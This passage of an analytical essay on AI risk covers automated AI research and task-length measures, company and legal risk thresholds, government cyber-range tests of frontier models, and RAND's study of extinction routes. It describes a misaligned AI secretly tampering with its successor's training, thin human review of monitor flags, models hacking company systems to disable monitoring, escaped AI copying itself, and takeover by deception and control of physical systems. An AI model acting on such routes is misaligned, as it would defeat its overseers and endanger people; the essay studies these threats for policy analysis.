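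Anthropic's chief executive uses stronger language in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), writing in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation. He has evidence that outsiders lack, but his company benefits when people believe its products are extraordinary. In June, Anthropic warned that AI could design and train its own successors within two years. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that the company had reportedly filed to sell shares to the public only days earlier.

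Some of the danger would exist even if AI progress were no faster than it is today. A misaligned AI doing research could tamper with the training or testing of its successor without anyone noticing, and the successor could do the same to the next model. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's monitoring systems flag about 100,000 records of AI activity a week, and people review only about 50 of them.

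### METR's task lengths

METR's estimate of how long a task AI can complete is the best-known measure of how close AI is to doing research alone. METR times skilled people on a set of computer tasks, mostly software engineering, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. According to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says slow AI sprints as it files a confidential IPO*, Anthropic said in June that this length had risen from 4 minutes for Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and that the doubling time had fallen from seven months to about four.

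An AI that fails half the time needs someone to check its work. Chan and colleagues reported in March that the best model could manage tasks of only 1 hour and 10 minutes at a stricter standard of 80% success. A long research project can involve many tasks in a row, so small failure rates add up. If a project has 20 steps and the AI gets each right 95% of the time, it completes the project without a mistake only 36% of the time.

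METR's tasks are now too short to measure the newest models. The longest take people 16 hours, and Ord notes that METR says the current version of its test can't measure anything beyond that. If the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, a model that can handle 12-hour tasks would have a successor past 16 hours in less than two months. Even a perfect score would show only that an AI can do this kind of task, and in freelance work, a project's length poorly predicted whether AI could complete it. A model could do a month of routine programming without producing a research idea worth testing.

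### What could stop the loop

In 11 of Field's interviews, people named limited computing power as a possible constraint. An automated researcher still has to test ideas by training models, and a million of them sharing enough chips for ten experiments would spend most of their time waiting. The simple model above leaves this out because it includes only the computing power used to run the researchers. Pistillo and colleagues cite AI researchers who think that a company employing all the most brilliant people in the world, but with a hundredth of its current computing power, would probably make less progress than is being made today.

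AI could partly get around limited computing power by choosing better experiments, catching errors before an expensive run begins, and reducing the computing power each run needs. The world's AI computing power has also been doubling about every seven months. But some ideas work in small models and fail in large ones, so researchers still have to run expensive tests on large models. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) accepts that limits on computing power or training data may slow software progress. Limited computing power is probably the best reason to expect automated research to speed up progress several times, rather than several hundred times, in its first years.

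Diminishing returns are harder to assess. The growth models already include them, so the dispute is about how strong they are, and recent experience can't settle it. Ord shows that a company can't tell from its returns over a limited period whether the process will eventually explode, because they could change later. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, reached a similar conclusion in its report on a 2025 expert workshop. The participants disagreed about whether progress would accelerate or level off, and their assumptions about how AI research works differed so much that new data might not resolve the disagreement.

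Progress will presumably level off eventually, as it runs into limits on hardware, algorithms or training data. This would prevent a catastrophe only if it happened early enough. If an intelligence explosion made AI a thousand times more efficient before it stopped, a company with 10 million AI workers could run 10 billion on the same chips.

A third objection concerns research taste, the ability to tell which ideas are worth pursuing. In 15 of Field's interviews, people distinguished between having good ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the first to be harder for AI. Most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable. Even experts struggle to recognize the valuable ones in advance, so AI has few reliable examples to learn from. Ord makes the related point that much recent progress has come from training AI on problems with answers a computer can check, and that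 performance may level off on problems without such answers.

Early signs suggest that AI can learn some research taste. Chan and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI predicted which of two research ideas would do better on standard tests, sometimes outperforming human experts. In one recent Anthropic project, AI agents designed every experiment, and the only meaningful human role was setting the overall direction. Taste may matter less if AI can try many more ideas than people. But trying ideas takes computing power, so a company with poor taste would run out of it sooner.

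These objections make an overnight jump to superintelligence unlikely, but a few years of unusually fast progress remain plausible. Safety research could then fall far behind, especially because it is harder to measure whether an AI is safe than whether it is capable.

### Anthropic tries to slow down

Amodei's September essay proposed slowing AI development in three steps: independent evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments such as China's. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent AI from building its own successors without human involvement. Amodei still rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

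The speed limit would be a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which a company couldn't use a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of later ones. In Ord's terms, this sets a minimum generation time. It would rule out a vertical asymptote if it covered every improvement, but it could still allow very fast growth. In the example based on Solomonoff, the minimum cycle was three months, and computers still improved 16-fold a year.

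Lifland (2026) estimated the effect of a waiting period in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favors a pause as soon as possible. If a wait of 60 to 90 days applied to every improvement from January 2027, it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about 2 months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. The second delay is longer presumably because AI would go through more rounds of improvement before reaching that point. Both estimates are very uncertain.

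Anthropic has adopted a much shorter version as an experiment. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research aimed at improving AI capabilities. Lifland estimates that continuing this wait throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the same two milestones by about 2 and 4 weeks. In a scathing response, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström supposes that dangerous AI is six generations of Claude away, in which case the waits would add up to 84 days.

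The company also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no specific incident prompted the decision. According to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), Amodei wrote that the delay could last longer if safety and security hadn't improved enough by January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

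The delay to this one training run may be substantial commercially, but Lifland estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. The rest of Anthropic's research continues during the delay, including AI's work on its successors. The delay's value for safety therefore depends mostly on how much Anthropic improves its security and alignment before the run begins.

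## Cyberattack ability and the risk thresholds set by companies and laws

AI companies and lawmakers decide how carefully to handle a model by considering one danger at a time, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. They rarely ask whether the model has reached human parity. For each danger, they set a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model would make that danger much worse and its developer must use stronger safeguards. This approach is sensible if AI's abilities are as uneven as the tests of office work, freelance projects and mathematics suggest, because a model could be very good at hacking but bad at bookkeeping.

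Outsiders can test claims about a model's cyberattack ability. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had crossed its highest threshold for this ability, and a British government institute has since tested the model by having it attack a simulated company.

### What "High" and "Critical" mean

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model rated High would significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model rated Critical could create an unprecedented kind of threat, and OpenAI must have safeguards while developing it, whether or not a release is planned.

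In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes a bottleneck that limits how many attacks people can carry out, for example by automating entire operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems, and write working attacks that exploit them, without human help.
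- It can devise a new strategy for attacking a well-defended target and carry it out from start to finish, when someone gives it only a general goal.

Neither condition depends on how well the model does any other work. For some other dangers, OpenAI still compares AI with people. It rates a model High in self-improvement if the model helps its researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer would. It rates a model Critical if the model is a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI make a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time the same progress took in 2024.

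OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for complying with California and European law, has three tiers for loss of control. A model reaches the middle tier when it is about as useful as a human expert on complex, sustained tasks and can reliably evade detection. It reaches the top tier when it is better than the best experts at most complex projects. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, but they reintroduce a threshold close to human parity for the danger that most resembles a takeover.

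Other companies treat cyberattack ability differently. In early 2025, one cyberattack threshold in Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework was the ability to cut the cost of a high-impact attack at least tenfold. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no cyberattack threshold at that time and listed the ability only as something to study.

The biological thresholds follow the same pattern. In OpenAI's version, a High model could give meaningful help to someone with only basic technical training who wanted to create a known threat. A Critical model could help an expert create a dangerous new one, or do the whole job without people. OpenAI thinks this could cause millions of deaths, so the link to catastrophe is clearer than for hacking. The ability is also much harder to test. Researchers can test hacking by letting a model attack a network built for the purpose, but they can't let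 a volunteer try to make a weapon with a model's help. Companies therefore tend to act when they can't rule out that a model has the ability. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards in May 2025 because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed the company's threshold for such weapons.

### How much harm counts as a catastrophe

OpenAI uses "severe harm" to mean harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic used similar numbers to explain what it meant by catastrophic risk in its first policy, in 2023. Google DeepMind has written about severe harm without giving a number.

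State laws set much lower thresholds. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve certain kinds of behavior, such as a model giving expert-level help with a weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature first passed, in 2025, set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, and later amendments brought the law closer to California's.

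*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from Apollo Research, uses a similar threshold. It sorts the ways people could lose control of AI into three degrees. A "deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and ends in human extinction. To separate a deviation from bounded loss of control, the report uses the threshold of economic damage at which the US Department of Homeland Security counts an event as national in its Strategic National Risk Assessment. In the 2011 assessment, that threshold was $100 million for an earthquake or a hurricane and $1 billion for a cyberattack on data.

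| Definition | People | Economic damage |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "severe harm" | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Anthropic, "catastrophic" (2023) | Thousands killed | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Google DeepMind, "severe" | No number | No number |
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
| New York, RAISE Act as first passed | At least 100 killed or seriously injured | At least $1 billion |
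| US national risk assessment, hurricane | – | More than $100 million |
| US national risk assessment, cyberattack on data | – | At least $1 billion |

A cyberattack that destroyed $2 billion of property could be a catastrophe under California law while causing at most 1% of the damage OpenAI calls severe. Both thresholds are far below an existential catastrophe. Eight thousand deaths, about one person in a million worldwide, would meet OpenAI's definition. Even the trillion dollars of damage in Carlsmith's fourth premise is only a few times OpenAI's figure.

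Low figures are reasonable, because if a rule applied only to extinction, it would be too late for the rule to help by the time anyone could show that it applied. But when a company rates a model Critical, it is warning of harm on the scale of a very bad war or natural disaster, from which humanity would recover. Stix and colleagues also leave gradual disempowerment out of their scale because it is too uncertain, and nothing in the table measures it.

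### From a weak network to a hardened one

The UK's AI Security Institute tests hacking ability on "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks where a model must plan and carry out a whole attack by itself. One range, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it. The institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The simulated company was small and badly defended, and the designers had deliberately left a way in. Mythos Preview failed on another simulation that includes industrial equipment,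 but it got stuck in the office computers, so the test didn't show whether it could attack the equipment.

OpenAI had been treating its new models as High in cybersecurity since February. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, which was still in development. OpenAI paused any work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said the company now believed Astra was Critical.

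The evidence included attacks on real software. Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that took over the computer when the browser opened a file. It attacked a hardened operating system in a similar way, giving an ordinary user full control. Astra also scored 100% on a benchmark that tests the ability to write attacks for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model had seen those flaws in training, so it built another test from 20 newer flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

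The security firm Irregular worked with OpenAI on the evaluation. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra solved none of the challenges in the hardest tier.

The AI Security Institute then tried the models on its hardest range, Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. The institute had spent five months building it, following many standard defensive practices, and left no deliberate way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports these results:

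| Model | Completed runs in which it took over the network | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The five-hour figure in the headline is for GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which cost about $50. Its median run cost roughly $11 an hour. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen a model do on its ranges before. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

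### How realistic was the test?

The institute turned off the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its public products, so the result doesn't show what an ordinary customer could do with the model. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists several other reasons for caution. The network had automated security controls but no security team watching it. It was smaller than most companies' networks and had no real users or cloud systems. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than the institute intended. The models had no passwords but were in roughly the position of an attacker who already has a foothold in the network.

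The setup error can't explain the whole result, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same range. But because of the error, the test provides little evidence about breaking in from outside, which the institute plans to test separately. The missing security team is a bigger problem. Fifteen hours is a long time to go unnoticed on a monitored network, and a model that can find a way through may still be bad at hiding its activity. The institute draws no conclusion about whether Astra could avoid detection or do real damage.

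However, the institute calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling". A better setup might improve the same models' results, and even GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions.

The institute thinks its results support the Critical rating, because the models attacked a hardened target in a new way when given only a general goal. This depends on the meaning of "hardened", which OpenAI's framework doesn't define precisely, and someone could reasonably argue that a network with nobody guarding it doesn't qualify. But the rating is also based on OpenAI's earlier observation of Astra breaking real browsers and operating systems, which are no easier to break without a security team.

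### The attacks of autumn 2026

For some time, better hacking models led to many more software fixes than attacks. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates by September, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks. In early November, Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. Martin (2026) noted in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had still not seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws.

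Three weeks later the center said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers use software that security professionals wrote to test their own defenses. They connect it to cheap open models or to models they reach through illegal resellers. This makes attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. However, the center found that none of the weaknesses they exploit are new, and that the AI agents' tools offer nothing a typical attacker didn't already have.

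That description fits OpenAI's High threshold much better than its Critical one, since the High threshold is about more attacks of a familiar kind. The harm to the public so far seems to come mainly from people deliberately misusing models of ordinary ability.

The rise in recorded software flaws is also less alarming than it looks. In November, the technology site Clubic reported that the number recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI. Defenders often find these flaws first, and the share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

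Even when the share of flaws that attackers exploit holds steady, the number can grow. At 1.4%, attackers would have exploited about 1,400 of this year's flaws, compared with fewer than 700 of last year's. If those figures are roughly right, the defenders' extra work has kept the share from rising while the number of flaws in criminal use has doubled. That is a serious problem for the organizations affected, but it is far below any company's definition of severe harm.

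### A dangerous ability without a catastrophe

When OpenAI rated Astra Critical, the best published score on the Remote Labor Index was about one in six freelance projects, set by another company's model. Astra might do better, but it would have to do far better to match freelancers across the board. AI therefore seems to have become able to break into a well-defended network by itself before it could match people at work, and a government that waited for parity before taking precautions would have waited too long.

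The same case counts against the idea that a dangerous ability leads quickly to disaster. OpenAI released Astra in early September, and three months later nobody has used it to cause severe harm, as far as anyone knows. But even if the chance of a catastrophic attack were 10% a year, there would be a 97% chance of getting through three months without one, so the lack of an attack so far is good evidence only against the most extreme fears.

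Restricted access is part of the explanation. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests, added systems that check for misuse, and at first limited its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. To get what the institute tested, an attacker would have to defeat those protections or steal the model.

Ordinary break-ins also add up to severe harm very slowly. Suppose an attacker had GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards and $1 million to spend, enough for about 6,000 attempts at $168 each. If 1% of them succeeded against real companies and each success did $10 million of damage, the total would be $600 million. Reaching $200 billion would take 20,000 successful break-ins, and defenders would presumably react long before then. An attack is more likely to reach OpenAI's level of harm if it hits something that millions of people depend on, such as a payment system or a power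 grid, but Zero Energy contained nothing of that kind.

Hacking ability could also make other dangers worse, which may matter more for humanity's survival than the direct damage. OpenAI's framework includes the possibility that a model breaks into the company's own systems and disables the monitoring that guards against the other dangers. Karnofsky's scenario, in which an escaped AI copies itself onto other people's servers, depends on the AI first being an excellent hacker. The Zero Energy test makes that level of skill easier to believe, but it doesn't show that a model could escape from a company that was monitoring it, since internet access was off and nobody was monitoring the network.

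The restrictions may not work for long, because anyone can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, which people can download and run themselves. The AI Security Institute found that such models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading ones in hacking ability in 2025, and that the gap later narrowed. With a lag of 6 to 10 months, they would match Astra between March and July 2027. The institute warns that its measurements predate the most recent jumps in ability, so the gap could now be wider. A company's threshold applies only to its own models, so at best it gives defenders some months to repair their systems before everyone has the same ability.

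### Vague thresholds that companies set for themselves

The most thorough criticism of this approach is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" instead of stating what the company will do, such as whether it will pause development. It is often unclear who makes the final decision.

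Stelling and colleagues scored companies' written frameworks, so a company with a poor framework could still behave well. They also accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But a company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, so most companies could score much higher by using practices that already exist.

OpenAI's safeguards for Astra show how hard it is to check a vague commitment. The framework requires the company to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified the safeguards the model needs. *Path to Astra* says OpenAI's safeguards aim to stop malicious users and prevent the model from taking unauthorized actions, and concludes that they "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.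 If each attempt were independent, someone who tried eight times would have about a 50% chance of getting past the refusals at least once. OpenAI has other layers of protection, and they may well be good enough, but an outsider can't tell which safeguards would count as insufficient. A forum post titled *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already called the company's standard for High models "super vague" for the same reason.

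Companies can also change their own rules. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had once promised not to release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk. After the April 2025 revision, it was willing to release a High model with suitable safeguards, and it would consider releasing a Critical one if a rival had already released something similar. Allowing the release of High models is a smaller change than it sounds, because the older rule applied to the risk that remained after safeguards. The exception for rivals is more worrying, because if each company may do what another has done, the least careful one sets the standard for all. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors.

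OpenAI presents its revisions as improvements. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it promised a sharper focus on the risks that matter most and stronger requirements for safeguards. It wrote the original framework in 2023, well before any model had these abilities, and if the framework couldn't be changed, it would now contain many bad guesses. OpenAI has also sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold only because it couldn't rule this out, as with Astra in August.

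Astra is fairly good evidence for the company's side. OpenAI declared its own model Critical three months before the AI Security Institute published its results, delayed parts of the model's development, and held back some larger training runs. A company that always interpreted vague rules in its own favor would not have done this. But the delay was short. OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after announcing that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating, and saying that a model is too good at hacking can also work as advertising. Having to keep a finished model off the market for a year while competitors sold theirs would be a harder test.

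Laws make the frameworks somewhat more binding. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework, as Stelling and colleagues point out, but it is unclear what would count as a violation, and vaguer promises are harder to break. The fine is also far smaller than the cost of delaying a leading model.

The US government can act much more forcefully. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order that month had called for a voluntary arrangement in which companies would give the government early access to their models, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026)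 describes the result as licensing in practice. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. OpenAI's definition of Critical, by contrast, is public, so outsiders can argue about whether Astra meets it.

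## Could AI kill everyone? RAND's study of three extinction routes

OpenAI's highest threshold concerns harm that would leave nearly everyone alive. Killing everyone would be far harder, and most arguments about AI and extinction include little detail on how AI would physically do it. *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, 2025), a study for RAND, is an exception.

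Vermeer explains the method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team hypothesized that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They then tried to refute this by examining nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate heating of the planet. They counted only the death of every human as extinction, not a collapse of civilization with survivors. Like Karnofsky, they asked whether AI could cause extinction, not whether it would try.

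Finding one convincing scenario would refute the hypothesis, but failing to find one would prove little. In 1900, for example, no physicist could have described a nuclear weapon. Even people who are very worried about AI have trouble describing such scenarios. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic over how AI companies were behaving, wrote in September 2026 that "it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios", according to ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026).

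This weakness matters more for superintelligence than for human-level AI. Some people expect a superintelligence to use technology that doesn't exist yet, such as advanced nanotechnology, and the study offers little evidence about that. An AI roughly as capable as human experts would probably have to rely on dangers those experts already understand, at least until many copies of it had done years of research.

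### Nuclear war

Nine countries together have more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon conclude that even if an AI launched every warhead, some people would probably survive. People live in too many places for the explosions to reach everyone, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland. The fires would also produce less ash than the asteroid impact that wiped out the dinosaurs. If a nuclear war and the famine after it killed 99% of humanity, 80 million people would still be alive.

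A commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* was more pessimistic in October 2026. It identified 17 threats to human health, and *Humanity could become extinct by 2100* (Williams, 2026) reports that the commission thought two of them could end humanity this century in the most extreme scenarios: a nuclear war that caused a global famine, and the use of AI to develop biological weapons. The commission also considers both outcomes improbable, and RAND calls extinction from a single nuclear winter unlikely, not impossible, so the two disagree less than they seem to.

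RAND also found that AI couldn't cause the use of nuclear weapons "at present" because of strict safeguards in their control systems. According to ABC News, the report says this could change if governments gave AI a role in nuclear decisions or if AI gained unauthorized access. This finding could therefore go out of date quickly, but the argument about survivors should last longer because it depends on how many people there are and where they live.

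### Disease

A disease that killed 99.99% of the world's 8 billion people would leave 800,000 survivors. Vermeer thinks even a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A disease would have to kill 99.9999% of people to leave only 8,000.

These figures assume that everyone catches the disease. If one person in a thousand avoided infection, because they lived somewhere remote or isolated themselves in time, 8 million people would survive however deadly it was. Vermeer thinks engineered diseases could probably kill nearly everyone they infected, so he sees communities that would isolate themselves as the main obstacle to extinction. An AI trying to cause extinction would have to find those communities and kill them some other way.

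RAND's researchers couldn't determine whether engineered disease is a likely extinction risk, but they couldn't rule it out. They also imagined people, not an autonomous AI, overseeing such an attack. That makes it mainly a case of misuse, in which an AI that is bad at most jobs could still be dangerous by helping with one part of the work.

### Heating the planet

Vermeer argues that ordinary climate change wouldn't cause extinction even if AI accelerated it, because people could move as far as the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Enough of them would make the whole Earth uninhabitable, including remote islands.

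Of the three routes, this one has the strongest physical case for extinction, but AI's contribution to it is the hardest to see. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report as calling it "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", though the report adds that it is unclear how AI would help bring it about. Vermeer estimates that it would take a few hundred million tons of gas, which is less than the world's annual output of plastic but would still require a very large industry. A human-level AI could place orders and falsify paperwork, but it would also have to keep inspectors, workers and climate scientists from realizing what was happening.

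### What an AI would need

The report lists four things an AI would need in order to cause extinction:

- the aim of causing it
- control of the physical systems involved, such as weapons or factories
- the ability to persuade or deceive people and avoid detection
- the ability to survive and keep operating without people to maintain it

Becoming more capable doesn't by itself give an AI the aim of killing everyone. Carlsmith's argument explains why an AI might seek power, but not why it would want everyone dead. A person could give an AI that aim, though very few people want to kill all of humanity, including themselves.

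Human-level AI could probably deceive people into giving it some help, since fraudsters already do this from a computer. Keeping a huge industrial project secret for years would be much harder, because thousands of people would see part of it.

AI could gain some control of physical systems. GPT-6 Astra can already break into a hardened computer network, and some factories and power stations can be reached through networks. But an intruder can only make a factory do what its machines and staff can do. Robots would give an AI more freedom, and a separate RAND paper warns that millions of them could one day be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". What human-level AI could do in the physical world may therefore depend more on the number of robots than on the AI.

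Survival without people is the requirement that human-level AI most clearly fails to meet. According to the report, once a disease had killed enough people, the infrastructure that AI currently depends on "would almost certainly shut down". The AI would still have to hunt for survivors after that. Human helpers couldn't solve this problem, because they would be survivors too. The AI would need robots for all its upkeep, so it would have to match people at a lot of physical work as well as at computer work.

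Heating the planet may be an exception, since the gases would keep trapping heat after the AI had stopped. The Sociable's requirements for this route don't include survival without people, although Vermeer writes that an AI would need all four abilities to succeed. He also thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) argues that AI could lead to human extinction without reaching human level. RAND's findings make this believable if people do most of the work and AI helps with the hardest parts, but much less believable if an AI acts alone, because it would need a wider range of skills than any office job requires.

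### Do combined disasters change the arithmetic?

A month after the report came out, a group called the Existential Risk Observatory replied with *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It objected that RAND had considered only three routes and had asked whether each could kill everyone by itself. An AI would have no reason to limit itself to those three routes or to use only one at a time.

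Two disasters that each killed 99% of the people still alive would leave 800,000 survivors, as many as a single, far deadlier disaster that killed 99.99%. But this calculation assumes that surviving one disaster doesn't improve a person's chances in the next. The people who escaped a pandemic would mostly be in remote places, where they would also be safer from bombs, so a combination would probably leave more survivors than the calculation gives.

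The report acknowledges that a capable attacker might combine several methods. It also says that a small population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, so humanity could die out long after the attack. *Extinction of the human species*, a scholarly review, notes that some past cataclysms might have wiped out humans if they had happened today. But such events are very rare, and a small population can recover quickly by comparison. If 800,000 survivors increased by only 0.1% a year, they would number 8 million after about 2,300 years. The greater danger would be an attacker that remained active and kept the population from growing.

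### Taking control before killing anyone

The Existential Risk Observatory's main criticism is that conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. When German bombers destroyed the center of Rotterdam in May 1940, about 1,150 people died, and the Netherlands surrendered. By this count, taking control of the country required killing only about 0.01% of its 9 million people. An AI that took control of humanity in a similar way could then cause extinction "by any means and over any timespan".

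The figure of 0.01% makes conquest look too easy. It leaves out the soldiers who had died in the previous days, and the Dutch surrendered because a powerful army had already invaded and could bomb more cities. An AI would have to threaten every major country just as credibly. The Dutch got their country back after five years, when foreign armies drove the Germans out, but if an AI controlled the whole world, nobody outside its control would be left to do the same.

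The point about time is stronger. If a permanent ruler used no violence but prevented enough births to shrink the population by 2% a year, the population would fall from 8 billion to 8,000 in about 680 years. The ruler wouldn't need a perfect weapon or secrecy, and it would have centuries to build robots and find isolated communities. Most of the obstacles in RAND's study apply to an attacker that people can still resist.

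An AI in that position might have less reason to kill people, however, since they would no longer threaten it. Extinction would then depend on whether the AI had some use for the land and energy that humans need, and whether it cared what happened to people. Humans have driven many other species to extinction without wanting to, mostly by taking over their habitat. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* likewise argues that a catastrophe doesn't require intent to harm people. RAND's report concludes that extinction isn't plausible unless someone deliberately seeks it, but that conclusion covers only its three scenarios, not a world that AI already runs.

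### Disempowerment is easier than extinction

Disempowering humanity would be easier than killing everyone because an AI would need to meet only two of RAND's four requirements, controlling important physical systems and persuading or deceiving people. It wouldn't need to want anyone dead or, as in Karnofsky's scenario, to manage without human workers. It also wouldn't have to reach every remote island, because a few thousand free people on an island couldn't stop it from deciding everyone else's future.

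Besides extinction and permanent disempowerment, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* considers a third kind of existential catastrophe, in which some people survive but civilization can never recover. A nuclear war that left 80 million people alive could be this kind of catastrophe if the survivors permanently lost the ability to rebuild. RAND's study excludes both disempowerment and collapse, so its findings about survivors are little evidence about either.

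That is a limit of the study's scope more than an error. Its question was whether AI could kill everyone, and it gives good reasons to think this would be extremely difficult for human-level AI acting alone. RAND addresses the other danger in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, which describes situations in which people fail to restrain an autonomous AI as "increasingly plausible".

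The Existential Risk Observatory hasn't shown that taking control would be easy, either. Lawfare, discussing a book by Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, treats it as an open question whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), this year's International AI Safety Report judged that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control. That judgment predates Astra, but breaking into a company's network falls far short of governing a country.

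The distinction matters for policy because Vermeer uses the study to argue against halting AI development. He thinks people shouldn't give up AI's benefits to avoid such an uncertain catastrophe. There may be good arguments for that position, but a study of extinction can't settle it, since a halt would also reduce the chance of a takeover that left most people alive. His other recommendations include fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most dangerous greenhouse gases and better monitoring for pandemics. These would make extinction less likely whether an AI or a person tried to cause it, but would do little to keep people in charge of their governments and economies.

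## The objection that capability is not power: AI as normal technology

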